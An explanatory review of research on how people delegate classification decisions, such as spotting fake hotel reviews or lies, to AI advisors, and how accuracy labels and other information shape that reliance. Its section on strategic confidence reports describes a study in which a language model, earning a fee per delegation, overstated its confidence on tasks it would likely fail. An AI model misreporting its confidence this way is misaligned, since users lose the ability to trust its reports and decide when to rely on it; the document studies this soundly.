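# Delegating classification decisions to AI advisors: how information shapes people's reliance

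## What it means to hand a classification to an AI advisor

Many jobs involve sorting cases into categories. A moderator decides whether a review is fake, an investigator whether a speaker is lying, a dermatologist whether a mole is malignant. AI systems now offer answers to these questions, and people have to decide how much of the work to leave to them. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how people make that choice, how it changes when they learn more about the system, the task or their own ability, and whether they treat an AI advisor differently from a human one.

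Two positive reviews of the James, a hotel in Chicago, illustrate the choice. One mentions first-class service, modern rooms and sights within walking distance. The other describes an anniversary trip with a husband, "BEAUTIFUL" rooms and a good area for shopping. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) print both in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* and reveal in a footnote that the anniversary review was made up.

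Suppose a reader has to label that review as genuine or invented. She can decide alone, or she can take an AI system's verdict as advice and then give her own answer. She can also delegate the decision by accepting the system's label as her answer before she sees it. With either advice or delegation, reliance is the degree to which her final decision follows the advisor.

### Delegation and advice

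Experiments set up delegation and advice differently. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people were each given thirty cases: ten hotel reviews, ten skin images and ten loan applications. For each case, they either answered themselves or chose one of ten AI systems and delegated to it. They saw the system's prediction, and whether it was right, only after delegating. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 participants received advice instead. They read statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines, saw an AI lie detector's verdict on each, and made the final judgment themselves.

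A person who delegates a classification can judge only the advisor, because there is no answer yet to inspect, while a person who takes advice can compare the advisor's answer with what she has read. Delegating also means giving up the chance to step in when an answer looks absurd. So refusing to delegate to a system is consistent with accepting most of its advice.

Classification decisions can be delegated one case at a time or all at once. In the study by Erlei and colleagues, participants chose case by case, so they could keep the reviews they felt sure about and delegate the rest. A site that sends all its reviews to a classifier makes one choice for the whole task. It cannot select the cases that suit the classifier, and after a visible mistake it cannot change course until the choice comes up again.

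Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested how much control matters when people decide whether to adopt an algorithm. Their participants played firms that set prices against a rival over five long games. One group of 100 could hand over all pricing to the algorithm for the length of a game. Another 100 could have the same algorithm recommend prices and override it in any round. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% across games and groups, and was significantly higher in the group that could override. These rates don't carry over to classification, since people in a pricing game might refuse the algorithm in order to undercut a rival. The comparison between the groups is more useful, because they were offered the same algorithm with different amounts of control.

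A similar pattern appears in personal advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) introduced 121 people to three AI advisors and asked which, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants chose none of them 12% of the time when the task was to consult an advisor, and 38% of the time when the advisor would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and concerned everyday moral dilemmas, which have no established correct answers, so the refusals may have been sensible.

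Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experimental studies and proposed that differences in who has the final say could explain why many findings seem to conflict. They suggest that people dislike giving up a decision entirely but welcome automated advice, and sometimes rely on it too much. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that it rests on relatively few studies. It doesn't explain why people dislike giving up decisions. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ask how much of this reluctance comes from discomfort with giving up authority to anyone, human or machine.

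The word "delegation" is also used more loosely. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies it to any consequential decision in which a person adopts an AI recommendation with little checking or thought. This is reasonable, since a moderator who clicks "accept" on every verdict without reading the review has effectively delegated. But the definition depends on how carefully the person was thinking, which is hard to observe, whereas an experimenter can always record whether the person chose before or after seeing the verdict.

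### Measuring reliance

A reader writes down her own label for each of ten reviews, genuine or invented, and an AI system labels them too. Each review is one or the other, so where the two labels differ, exactly one is right.

| Reader's own label | AI's label | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 5 |
| wrong | right | 3 |
| right | wrong | 1 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 |

Her own accuracy is 60% and the AI's is 80%.

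The delegation rate is the share of cases a person hands over. If someone gives four of ten reviews to the AI before seeing any verdict, their delegation rate is 40%. Erlei and colleagues compute it this way over each participant's thirty cases.

When the AI gives advice, reliance is usually measured by the switch rate, the share of cases in which the reader drops her own differing label for the AI's. If she sees all ten of the AI's verdicts, disagrees with four and switches once, she has switched in 25% of disagreements, or in 10% of all cases. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who confuses the denominators will badly misjudge how persuasive the AI was. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so a switch rate over all cases could hardly have exceeded a third even if people had always given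 way. Simple agreement is an even worse measure of persuasiveness, because the reader's final labels match the AI's on seven reviews although its advice changed only one of them.

Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight on advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, define it as

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

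In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Someone who first guessed 143 and then moved to 149 covered 6 of the 20 pounds between their guess and the advice, so they gave the advice a weight of 30%. Ignoring the advice gives 0%, and adopting it outright gives 100%. Very different habits can produce the same average. Over ten estimates, a person who ignores the advice four times, moves halfway five times and adopts it once averages 35%, as does a person who moves 35% of the way every time. According to Logg and colleagues, earlier research on advice from other people usually found averages of 30–35%, although moving halfway is generally more accurate when the advice comes from one randomly chosen person.

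In a two-category task, this measure reduces to the switch rate, because the weight given to the advice in any single disagreement is either 0% or 100%, and the formula divides by zero when the person and the advisor agree. A reader whose confidence in "invented" falls from 95% to 55% after seeing the AI's verdict still counts as ignoring it.

None of these measures shows whether the reliance was wise. Over-reliance means following the advisor where one's own judgment would do better, and under-reliance means following one's own judgment where the advisor would do better. The reader's single switch gives a switch rate of 25% whichever review she made it on, but the outcomes differ. If she switched on one of the three reviews that the AI had right, she ends with seven correct labels and two cases of under-reliance. If she switched on the one review where she was right and the AI wrong, she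 ends with five correct labels, one case of over-reliance and three of under-reliance.

Berger and colleagues apply these terms case by case, so rejecting accurate advice is under-reliance and accepting inaccurate advice is over-reliance. This standard is clear but harsh, because people could not know at the time whether the advice was accurate. A reader who is right 60% of the time does better on average by deferring to a system that is right 80% of the time, but under this standard she over-relies on it whenever she accepts its wrong answer about a review.

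Average accuracy is the more natural standard for delegation. A reader who is right 60% of the time and hands four of ten reviews, chosen at random, to an AI that is right 80% of the time can expect 4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 6.8 correct labels. She could expect 8 if she handed over all ten, so she under-relies on the AI. A reader who is right 90% of the time would over-rely if she delegated to the same system. The exception is a reader who can tell which cases suit her. In the table, she would get nine correct labels by keeping only the review that she has right and the AI has wrong, which is more than either would get alone.

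Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a human advisor of equal quality, and algorithm appreciation means relying on it more. Not all papers keep to this comparison. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), for instance, counts it as aversion when people reject an algorithm's advice in favor of their own opinion or another human's. Logg and colleagues object to treating these two preferences as the same. People discount advice from almost anyone, so a person who prefers her own answer to an algorithm's may simply be overconfident in her own judgment. To separate the two, they give two groups identical advice, label it as an algorithm's for one group and as people's for the other, and compare how much weight each group gives it.

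### Why researchers use lies and fake reviews

To count over-reliance, a researcher needs to know the right answer, and everyday life provides no reliable record of who lied. In an experiment, the researcher can ask people to lie or tell the truth and record which they did. Deception is also useful for studying reliance because most people are bad at spotting it, so they have a reason to want help.

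The standard figure for how accurately people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. Without training or special aids, people correctly classified 54% of messages as lies or truths. Guessing would have given 50%, because researchers usually present equal numbers of each. Averages for single groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread came from small samples. People also showed a truth bias, meaning they tended to believe what they heard. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

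That 54% depends on the base rate, the share of cases that belong to a category. Suppose only one message in ten were a lie and people still identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths correctly. They would be right about 60% of the time (0.1 × 47% + 0.9 × 61%), while somebody who believed every message would be right 90% of the time. The laboratory figure describes how well people tell lies from truths when the two are equally common, so it doesn't predict how often they are wrong in ordinary life.

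Most of those judges watched or listened to a speaker. Studies of written reviews usually use the dataset of Ott and colleagues, which contains 800 positive reviews of twenty Chicago hotels. The 400 genuine ones are five-star reviews from the travel site TripAdvisor. The researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, one dollar each to write the other 400. They asked each worker to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering customer review. They then chose genuine reviews of similar length, so that length would not reveal which reviews were fake. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) describes a later extension with 400 genuine and 400 invented negative reviews.

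The invented reviews are certainly fake, but some of the reviews labeled genuine may be fake too, because those labels depend on the honesty of TripAdvisor's reviewers. Ott and colleagues dropped first-time authors and kept to popular hotels to reduce this risk. The invented reviews were written by paid people in 2011, so results on them are weak evidence about spotting text written by a language model.

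Three undergraduates judged 160 of the reviews and scored 62%, 57% and 53%. Ott and colleagues could not rule out that two of them were guessing. One of the three called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, when half of them were. Telling judges the true proportions in advance seemed to reduce this bias toward calling reviews genuine, but their accuracy stayed about the same. In a later hotel-review experiment, one of those Berger and colleagues pooled, unaided participants were right 51.1% of the time.

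A fairly simple statistical classifier, trained on word sequences and psychological word categories, reached nearly 90% accuracy on the same dataset. It outperforms people by so much that anyone who insists on deciding alone gives up a lot of accuracy, which makes the reviews a good test of under-reliance. They test over-reliance only if the researcher supplies a poor system, and participants then have little ability to notice that it is poor. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't generalize well. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of automated verbal deception detectors at 60% to 90%, with limited success outside the domain of their training data.

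### What each kind of study can show

Theory can show what a person should do, given her aim and what she knows, but not whether people actually do it. Erlei and colleagues, for example, calculate when a buyer who wants the highest expected payoff should use an AI system of uncertain quality, and then compare real participants with that buyer. Researchers can use this kind of calculation to measure how far people fall short when they delegate too little.

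Controlled experiments can establish causes. Loconte and colleagues showed one random group an accuracy of 54% and another 89%, so they could attribute a difference in reliance to what the groups saw. But such experiments are artificial. The lie detector in that study was fictitious, and Erlei and colleagues used simulated AI systems and paid ten pence for a correct answer. Participants are also influenced by what they already believe about AI at the time, so the date of an experiment matters even when the AI in it is not real.

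Pooling data from several studies makes it easier to tell whether a result applies beyond one task. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on subjects ranging from colonoscopy images to news headlines. But the original studies' designs still limit what the pooled data can show. The same people judged the same cases both with and without advice in only five of the datasets. In the others, the effect of advice can only be estimated by comparing different people or different cases.

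Surveys can cover people and decisions that laboratory experiments cannot, but they record what people say, not what they do. *The social consequences of AI delegation* notes that most of the studies it draws on examine intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe reliance in decisions that matter. Records of use capture behavior with real stakes. Chugunova and Sele cite an observational study in which managers at a clothing retailer tended to reject a decision system's advice on markdowns. Calling this under-reliance would also require knowing which price would have earned more, which a log of accepted and rejected advice rarely shows.

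## Theory: when handing over a case pays

The simplest way to decide whether to delegate is to compare the person's accuracy with the AI's, as with the reader who was right about 60% of reviews and the AI that was right about 80%. This comparison is enough if the reader only cares about correct labels and can't tell which reviews she is more likely to get right. Most of the theory deals with cases where one of those conditions fails or she doesn't know the two accuracy rates.

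### Hidden and disclosed accuracy

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, state this rule for an experiment on lie detection. Their participants read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and chose which guess to submit. Only a correct submission could earn a bonus, so in the model a person wants the highest chance of being right.

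If the AI's accuracy is hidden, she can only go by her expectation, so she switches to the AI's guess when

expected accuracy > own accuracy.

If its accuracy is disclosed, she switches when

true accuracy > own accuracy.

Both comparisons involve the person's own accuracy, one against the accuracy they expect of the AI and the other against its true accuracy. Ties aside, disclosure therefore changes the person's choice exactly when their own accuracy lies between the AI's expected and true accuracy.

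Each AI advisor in the experiment classified 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts correctly. A hypothetical participant is right 45% of the time and expects any AI to be right 60% of the time.

| AI's true accuracy | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed | Gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | switches, 20% right | keeps own guess, 45% right | 25 points |
| 40% | switches, 40% right | keeps own guess, 45% right | 5 points |
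| 60% | switches, 60% right | switches, 60% right | none |

When the advisors' accuracy is hidden, she treats all three alike, and her results depend on which one she gets. Disclosing it helps her a lot with the worst advisor and not at all with the best.

A badly wrong belief can also be harmless. If she expected the 60% advisor to be 95% accurate, she would still be right to switch. When a wrong belief leads to the wrong choice, she loses the difference between her own accuracy and the AI's, which can't be larger than the error in her belief.

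In this model, disclosure never makes anyone less accurate, but that result depends on the assumption that people know their own accuracy. Suppose someone is right 50% of the time but believes it is 75%, and expects 80% from an AI that is really right 65% of the time. He hands the decision to the AI and scores 65% when its accuracy is hidden, but keeps his own guesses and scores 50% once he learns the true figure. He had overrated both himself and the AI, and disclosure corrected only his view of the AI. This is a realistic worry for lie detection, since Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people greatly overrated their ability to spot lies in videos.

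Participants in this experiment saw the AI's guess before choosing, so they were taking advice rather than delegating, but the same rule applies to both. Who decides doesn't matter in cases that both the person and the AI get right or both get wrong. The number of cases only the AI gets right, minus the number only the person gets right, equals the difference in their total correct answers. In the earlier table of ten reviews, those numbers were three and one, so the AI got two more right, for an accuracy of 80% compared with the person's 60%. A person who knows only these averages should therefore follow the AI in every disagreement whenever she should delegate every case.

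### Choosing which cases to hand over

People can usually consider more than average accuracy, because some cases look easier than others. Suppose half the reviews in a batch are easy for the reader and half are hard. She gets 90% of the easy ones right and 40% of the hard ones, while an AI gets 70% of each.

- If she labels everything herself, she scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%.
- If she delegates everything, she scores 70%.
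- If she keeps the easy reviews and delegates the hard ones, she scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%.
- If she delegates half of the reviews at random, she scores 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 70% = 67.5%.

The last two have the same delegation rate but differ by 12.5 points, so a delegation rate, like a switch rate, doesn't show whether the reliance was wise.

If she correctly recognizes a fraction *s* of the easy reviews and the same fraction of the hard ones, and delegates whatever she takes to be hard, her overall accuracy is 55% + 25% × *s*. This is 80% with perfect recognition and 67.5% if she guesses at random which reviews are hard. She beats full delegation only if *s* is above 60%. Below that, she would do better to delegate every review, including the ones she feels sure about.

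Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model this limit in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. The person sees some features of a case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a category, and she has to treat them all alike. For instance, a driver who doesn't know about a hidden driveway ahead will make the same choice about the autopilot as on any similar road. The person hands over a category if the machine's average performance in it is better than hers. If easy and hard reviews look alike to our reader, they form one category, in which she averages 65% against the AI's 70%. She therefore delegates all of them and can't gain the extra ten points that sorting them would bring.

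This also affects which AI she should want. Suppose a second system gets only 50% of the easy reviews right but 85% of the hard ones. Its average is 67.5%, which is lower than the first system's. But a reader who can sort the cases keeps the easy ones for herself, and together they score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 85% = 87.5%. A reader who can't sort is better off with the first system. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best delegate and the most accurate standalone machine can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses numerical actions with a squared-error penalty, so it doesn't transfer directly to classification, but the example shows that the most accurate machine isn't always the best delegate there either.

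A designer could try to find the best delegate by watching where people use a system and retraining it on those cases. In simulations by Greenwood and colleagues, this often produced a good delegate, but not always the best one, because people's choices depend on the current system. If they never use a flight-booking agent for business trips because it is bad at them, retraining on actual use will make it better at personal trips and leave it bad at business ones, even if a different design would have done well at both.

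### Picking a system by its label

So far the reader knew how good the AI was, or at least had only one AI to form a belief about. In the market simulated by Erlei and colleagues, people faced ten AI systems, some of which were lemons, the economists' term for low-quality goods that buyers can't tell from good ones. A good system is right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. The calculation assumes people are right 55% of the time on their own.

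Some participants saw an accuracy label on each system. Every good system carried a high-accuracy label, and so did one lemon in three. Such a lemon represents a system that does well on a test but badly on new cases because its training data were poor. The other lemons carried a low-accuracy label, so a low label always meant a lemon and nobody had a reason to pick a system with one.

How much should a high label raise someone's hopes? With six lemons in ten, there are four good systems, all with high labels, and two lemons that also have them. Four of the six systems with high labels are good, so the chance of getting a good one is 4/6, or about 67%. The general formula is Bayes' rule, with λ for the share of lemons:

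P(good | high label) = (1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3).

The expected accuracy of a system with a high label is the average accuracy of the two kinds, weighted by the probability of each kind given that label. With six lemons among the ten systems, it is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 15% = 65%. Picking at random from all ten gives an expected accuracy of 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%.

| Lemons in ten | High labels (good + lemon) | Chance that a high label means a good system | Accuracy of a blind pick | Accuracy of a pick among high labels |
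|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 + 1 | 87.5% | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 | 4 + 2 | 66.7% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 1 + 3 | 25% | 22.5% | 33.8% |

A person who is right 55% of the time should delegate in the first market and not in the third, with or without labels. The labels change her best choice only in the second market. Without labels, she should delegate if fewer than about 47% of the systems are lemons, and labels raise that threshold to about 72%.

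The labels are still useful in the first market, where they raise her accuracy from 67.5% to 80.6% although she delegates either way. This is a difference from the lie-detection model, in which information that doesn't change the decision to switch has no value. There the person had one advisor, whereas here she also has to choose among ten. (Participants did use the labels to avoid lemons, but they delegated about as often as people who saw none.)

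In the third market, four systems display an accuracy of about 90%. A participant who takes those labels at face value will delegate and be right only a third of the time. Although the experiment didn't disclose the number of lemons, a more careful participant could work it out. Participants knew that a third of the lemons had high labels, so the six systems with low labels had to be the other two thirds, which makes nine lemons among the ten systems.

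Erlei and colleagues' table of expected payoffs matches these parameters only in the entries for six lemons in ten. The other entries are off by up to 1.5 coins, in a game where a correct answer earned 30, but the errors don't change which choice is better.

### Risk, unequal mistakes and control

Erlei and colleagues assume that people are risk-neutral, and suggest risk aversion as one reason why participants delegated less than they should have. But in a single case, delegating doesn't change the payoff for a right answer or for a wrong one, so even a very cautious person should prefer a 67.5% chance of ten pence to a 55% chance. I'd expect risk aversion to explain a refusal if delegating brought the chance of both a larger prize and a larger loss.

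Risk does matter if one choice covers many cases. Suppose the reader has to pick one unlabeled system from the market with three lemons and use it for ten reviews. She has a 70% chance of about nine correct labels and a 30% chance of one or two. She would average 6.75 correct labels, against 5.5 if she does the work herself, but a cautious person could reasonably decline. In the experiment, the pool changed after every case, so a bad pick spoiled only one answer and participants faced little of this risk. Their stated willingness to take risks did not predict how often they delegated.

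The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose ten moles in a hundred are malignant. A system that calls every mole benign is 90% accurate but misses all ten cancers. A doctor who catches nine of the cancers but raises 19 false alarms is only 80% accurate. She avoids nine of the system's misses but adds 19 false alarms, so she is the better choice if a missed cancer is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

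Some people also like to decide for themselves. Economists call what people will give up to keep that control a control premium, and Greenwood and colleagues show how to add it to their model. Someone who values control as much as five points of accuracy will delegate only to an AI that is more than five points more accurate than she is. If the premium reflects her actual preferences, it isn't a mistake, although a researcher who counts correct answers will see it as under-reliance.

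### The cost of checking

Labeling a review takes time, and so does checking somebody else's label. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her chance of success with checking is

AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × share of errors she catches × own accuracy.

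If a worker is right 75% of the time on her own, the AI is right 65% of the time, and she catches half of its errors, her accuracy with the AI is 65% + 35% × 0.5 × 75% = 78.1%. So an AI that is less accurate than the worker can still improve her results if she checks its answers.

Whether she checks a label depends on what checking costs her. Suppose she earns 100 pence for a correct label and nothing for a wrong one, labelling a review by hand costs 12 pence of her time, and checking a label costs 4 pence.

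| What she does | If she catches half of the AI's errors | If she catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by hand | 63p | 63p |
| Delegates unchecked | 65p | 65p |
| Delegates and checks | 72p | 63.2p |

The good checker delegates and checks, which raises her accuracy from 75% to 78.1%. The poor checker delegates without checking, which lowers hers from 75% to 65%. Her choice is rational because the time she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses, but it leaves an employer who wanted accurate labels worse off. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

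A more accurate AI can make the problem worse. If the AI were right 60% of the time, delegating unchecked would earn the poor checker 60 pence, so she would do the reviews by hand and get 75% of them right. Raising the AI's accuracy to 65% leads her to delegate, and her accuracy drops from 75% to 65%. She switches all at once because her earnings change in proportion to the share she delegates, so she does best by delegating either everything or nothing. If she also overestimates the AI, she will delegate in even more situations where doing so lowers accuracy.

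Huang and colleagues use one clinician's records to illustrate how to fit the model to data. Over 38 patient cases, the clinician alone was right 44.7% of the time and the AI alone 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician was right 39.5% of the time and took about a third less time. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is very fragile, since the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% of 38 cases is a single case. They don't claim that the example confirms the model.

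For classification, the model probably undervalues checking in one respect and overvalues it in another. When there are only two categories, someone who finds that a label is wrong also knows the right one, so there is nothing to redo. But it's hard to see how someone could check whether a review is fake without reading and judging it, which is the work that delegation was supposed to save. The model also leaves out the possibility that a checker changes a right answer to a wrong one.

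Deciding which verdicts to check is similar to a problem in *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), where a reader can ignore, check or trust a research paper. Checking is better than ignoring if the chance that the paper is right, times the value of a correct result, exceeds the cost of the check. It is better than trusting if the chance that the paper is wrong, times the damage from a false result, exceeds that cost. If a correct result is worth 1, a false one does damage of 2 and a check costs 0.3, the reader should ignore papers with less than a 30% chance of being right, trust those above 85%, and check the ones in between. With these values for correct and false results, the reader should never check if a check costs more than about 0.67.

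*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the same three-way split for AI reasoning, with a low-effort score to settle the clear cases and a high-effort check for those in between. The lower threshold needs adjusting for AI verdicts, because a person who ignores a verdict can still use her own judgment, while a reader who ignores a paper gets nothing from it.

### Strategic confidence reports

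If an AI honestly reported its confidence in each answer, those reports would be the ideal guide to which cases to hand over or check. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty about an agent whose values may differ from one's own. It concludes that if the values differ at all, being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating one kind of case requires much less alignment, but the person still has to consider what purpose the AI's reports serve.

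Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. She should delegate if the AI's chance of success exceeds

1 − (cost of own effort − fee) / value of success.

If success is worth 10, the user's own effort costs 4 and the fee is 1, she does better by delegating when the AI's chance of success is above 70%. Before each task, the AI privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, and then reports "high" or "low" confidence. The user finds out whether the AI succeeded only if she delegates.

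Honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame any failure after a "high" report on bad luck, so the AI could exaggerate without harming its reputation and collect more fees. How much it exaggerates depends on how secure its reputation is. If the user would still trust it after a failure, the AI always reports "high". If one failure could end her trust, and future fees matter enough, the AI exaggerates only some of the time.

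Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the AI and told the model its true chance of success, so that any false report would be due to the incentives and not to poor self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. The user in these runs was a formula, so the result doesn't show how real people would respond to the model's reports.

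The effect on delegation can be calculated in the same way as for the labels. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. If its reports were honest, a "high" report would mean 90%, and the user should delegate. But the measured rates of "high" reports are 98.3% for the good half and 56% for the other, so the share of "high" reports that come from the good half is 0.983 / (0.983 + 0.56), or about 64%. The chance of success after a "high" report is then 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 30%, or about 68%. That is just under the 70% threshold, so a user who knew these rates would do every task herself, including those on which the AI has a 90% chance of success.

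Arghal and colleagues calculate that, across the situations they tested, a user who took the AI's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest AI. Knowing how the AI exaggerates would recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the AI reports "high" for both good and bad cases, and even a user who knows this cannot tell them apart.

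They also tried real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. The model's reported confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points higher inside it.

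## Experiments on information about the AI system

Better information could help people decide which AI system to use and which cases to hand over to it. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy labels greatly improved people's choice of system but had little effect on how many cases they delegated.

### A market with ten AI systems

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and divided them among seven groups. Six groups had fifty members each. They faced markets in which three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and saw either just the systems' names or also an accuracy label for each system. The seventh group had thirty members, who faced nine lemons but also saw a label for the quality of each system's training data. Only good systems had high data quality, so these participants could identify the good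 one with certainty.

In a review case, the participant saw the hotel review on the left of the screen. The right side showed the pool of ten AI systems and two buttons for giving her own answer. She had to move the cursor over a system to see its labels. A high accuracy label showed about 90% and a low one about 65%. The low label greatly overstated the accuracy of a lemon (a poor-quality system), which was right only 15% of the time.

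Participants who delegated a case saw the system's classification and whether it was right, while those who answered it themselves learned whether they were right but not how the AI systems would have done. Ten new systems replaced the old ones after every case, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it. Participants knew that the share of lemons stayed the same, but not what it was, and they estimated it twice during each task. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth ten pence, on top of a fixed payment of £2.50.

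### How labels affected choices and earnings

Participants delegated 60% of cases in the markets with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. These figures combine the groups with and without accuracy labels, because Erlei and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Participants adjusted far too little to the number of lemons, since a typical participant should have gone from delegating everything to delegating nothing as it rose.

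The six-lemon market is the clearest test of the labels because it is the only market where they change a typical participant's best choice. But the groups with and without labels both delegated about half of their cases.

The evidence is weaker for three lemons, where labels raised the estimated odds of delegating by about 80%, with a margin of error from a drop of a third to a nearly fivefold increase. Labels also raised the share of people who delegated all ten cases of a task by 16 percentage points. They may therefore have encouraged some people to delegate when most of the systems were good.

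The effect on which systems people picked is much clearer.

| Lemons in ten | Labels | Delegations that went to a lemon | Correct answers per ten cases | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 32.1% | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 3 | accuracy | 5.5% | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| 6 | none | 56.6% | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 6 | accuracy | 34.6% | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 9 | none | 92.2% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 9 | accuracy | 84.5% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | accuracy and data quality | 7.7% | 7.4 | 9.0 |

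The numbers of correct answers are estimates, because Erlei and colleagues plot average earnings without giving the figures. They report the differences between groups and how far the fully informed group fell short of the maximum. The last column shows what a person who is right 55% of the time could expect if she delegated everything or nothing, whichever was better.

Accuracy labels raised the number of correct answers per ten cases by about 1.2 with three lemons and 0.8 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The groups without labels that had six or nine lemons, and the group with accuracy labels that had nine, did worse than they could have expected to do by ignoring the AI systems.

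In Erlei and colleagues' regression, the labels made up for most, but not all, of the earnings lost when the number of lemons doubled. People with labels and six lemons still earned 14 coins less per ten cases than people with no labels and three lemons, which is about half of what one correct answer earns. This supports a slightly weaker claim than the one they suggest, that the labels offset the doubling.

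In another respect, people used the labels better than the paper suggests. According to Erlei and colleagues, the share of delegations that went to lemons was about optimal with three lemons, 15 points too high with six and 55 points too high with nine. These gaps match a benchmark of 10%, 20% and 30%, the share of all ten systems that are lemons with high labels. But a person who follows the labels picks only among the systems with high labels, so she will choose a lemon 12.5%, 33.3% or 75% of the time. By that standard, people in the six-lemon market chose almost as well as the labels allowed, and people in the nine-lemon market chose lemons about ten points too often.

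The 5.5% in the three-lemon market is oddly low. Nobody should be able to get far below 12.5% using accuracy labels alone, and with hundreds of delegations the gap is too large to be luck. Some detail of the display or the simulation may have helped people tell the systems apart.

People in the nine-lemon market made a different mistake. If they otherwise picked at random among the high labels, a rate of 84.5% means that over a third of their delegations went to systems with low labels, all of which were lemons. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the more capable participants may have stopped delegating, leaving those who understood the labels less well, and that the labels may have taken more effort to interpret when so many were misleading. A low label of 65% may also have looked acceptable to someone who expected to be right about half the time. Inattention is a less likely explanation,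 since this group inspected more systems than the other groups with accuracy labels did.

### What people learned without labels

People without labels could still learn how many lemons there were by delegating and watching the results. A blind pick is three times as likely to be right with three lemons as with nine. Suppose someone delegates ten cases and concludes that lemons are rare if at least five answers are right. She would correctly identify which of these two markets she was in more than nine times out of ten.

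Participants learned much less than that. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. How often they delegated changed slightly more than their estimates did. The regression implies that a person who began by delegating half of her cases would delegate about 67% by the last case in the three-lemon market and about 39% in the nine-lemon market. Erlei and colleagues note that learning in the three-lemon market happened early and then stalled.

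The feedback can explain some of the excessive pessimism in the three-lemon market. People learned about the AI systems only by delegating, and about one person in ten would see their first two blind picks both fail. Anyone who then stopped delegating would never find out that they had been unlucky. People who were too optimistic would keep delegating and keep receiving evidence against their view, so the feedback cannot explain the excessive optimism with nine lemons.

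### The deceptive reviews

Each participant judged ten positive hotel reviews, five genuine and five invented, after seeing one example of each. They rated their familiarity with the task at about two on a five-point scale.

Erlei and colleagues don't report a separate delegation rate for the reviews, but their analysis of this task excludes people who delegated all ten, so we can infer how many did so from the number missing. With three lemons, 24 of 100 people delegated every review, compared with 13 of 100 with six lemons and 4 of 100 with nine, combining the groups with and without accuracy labels. In the fully informed group, 8 of 30 did. The pattern was similar for loans and skin images.

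Erlei and colleagues found that when the AI market had three or nine lemons, participants who were more accurate than the market at spotting fake reviews delegated fewer reviews than those who were less accurate. With six lemons, there was no clear difference. The researchers conclude that people are sensitive to how their own accuracy compares with the market's.

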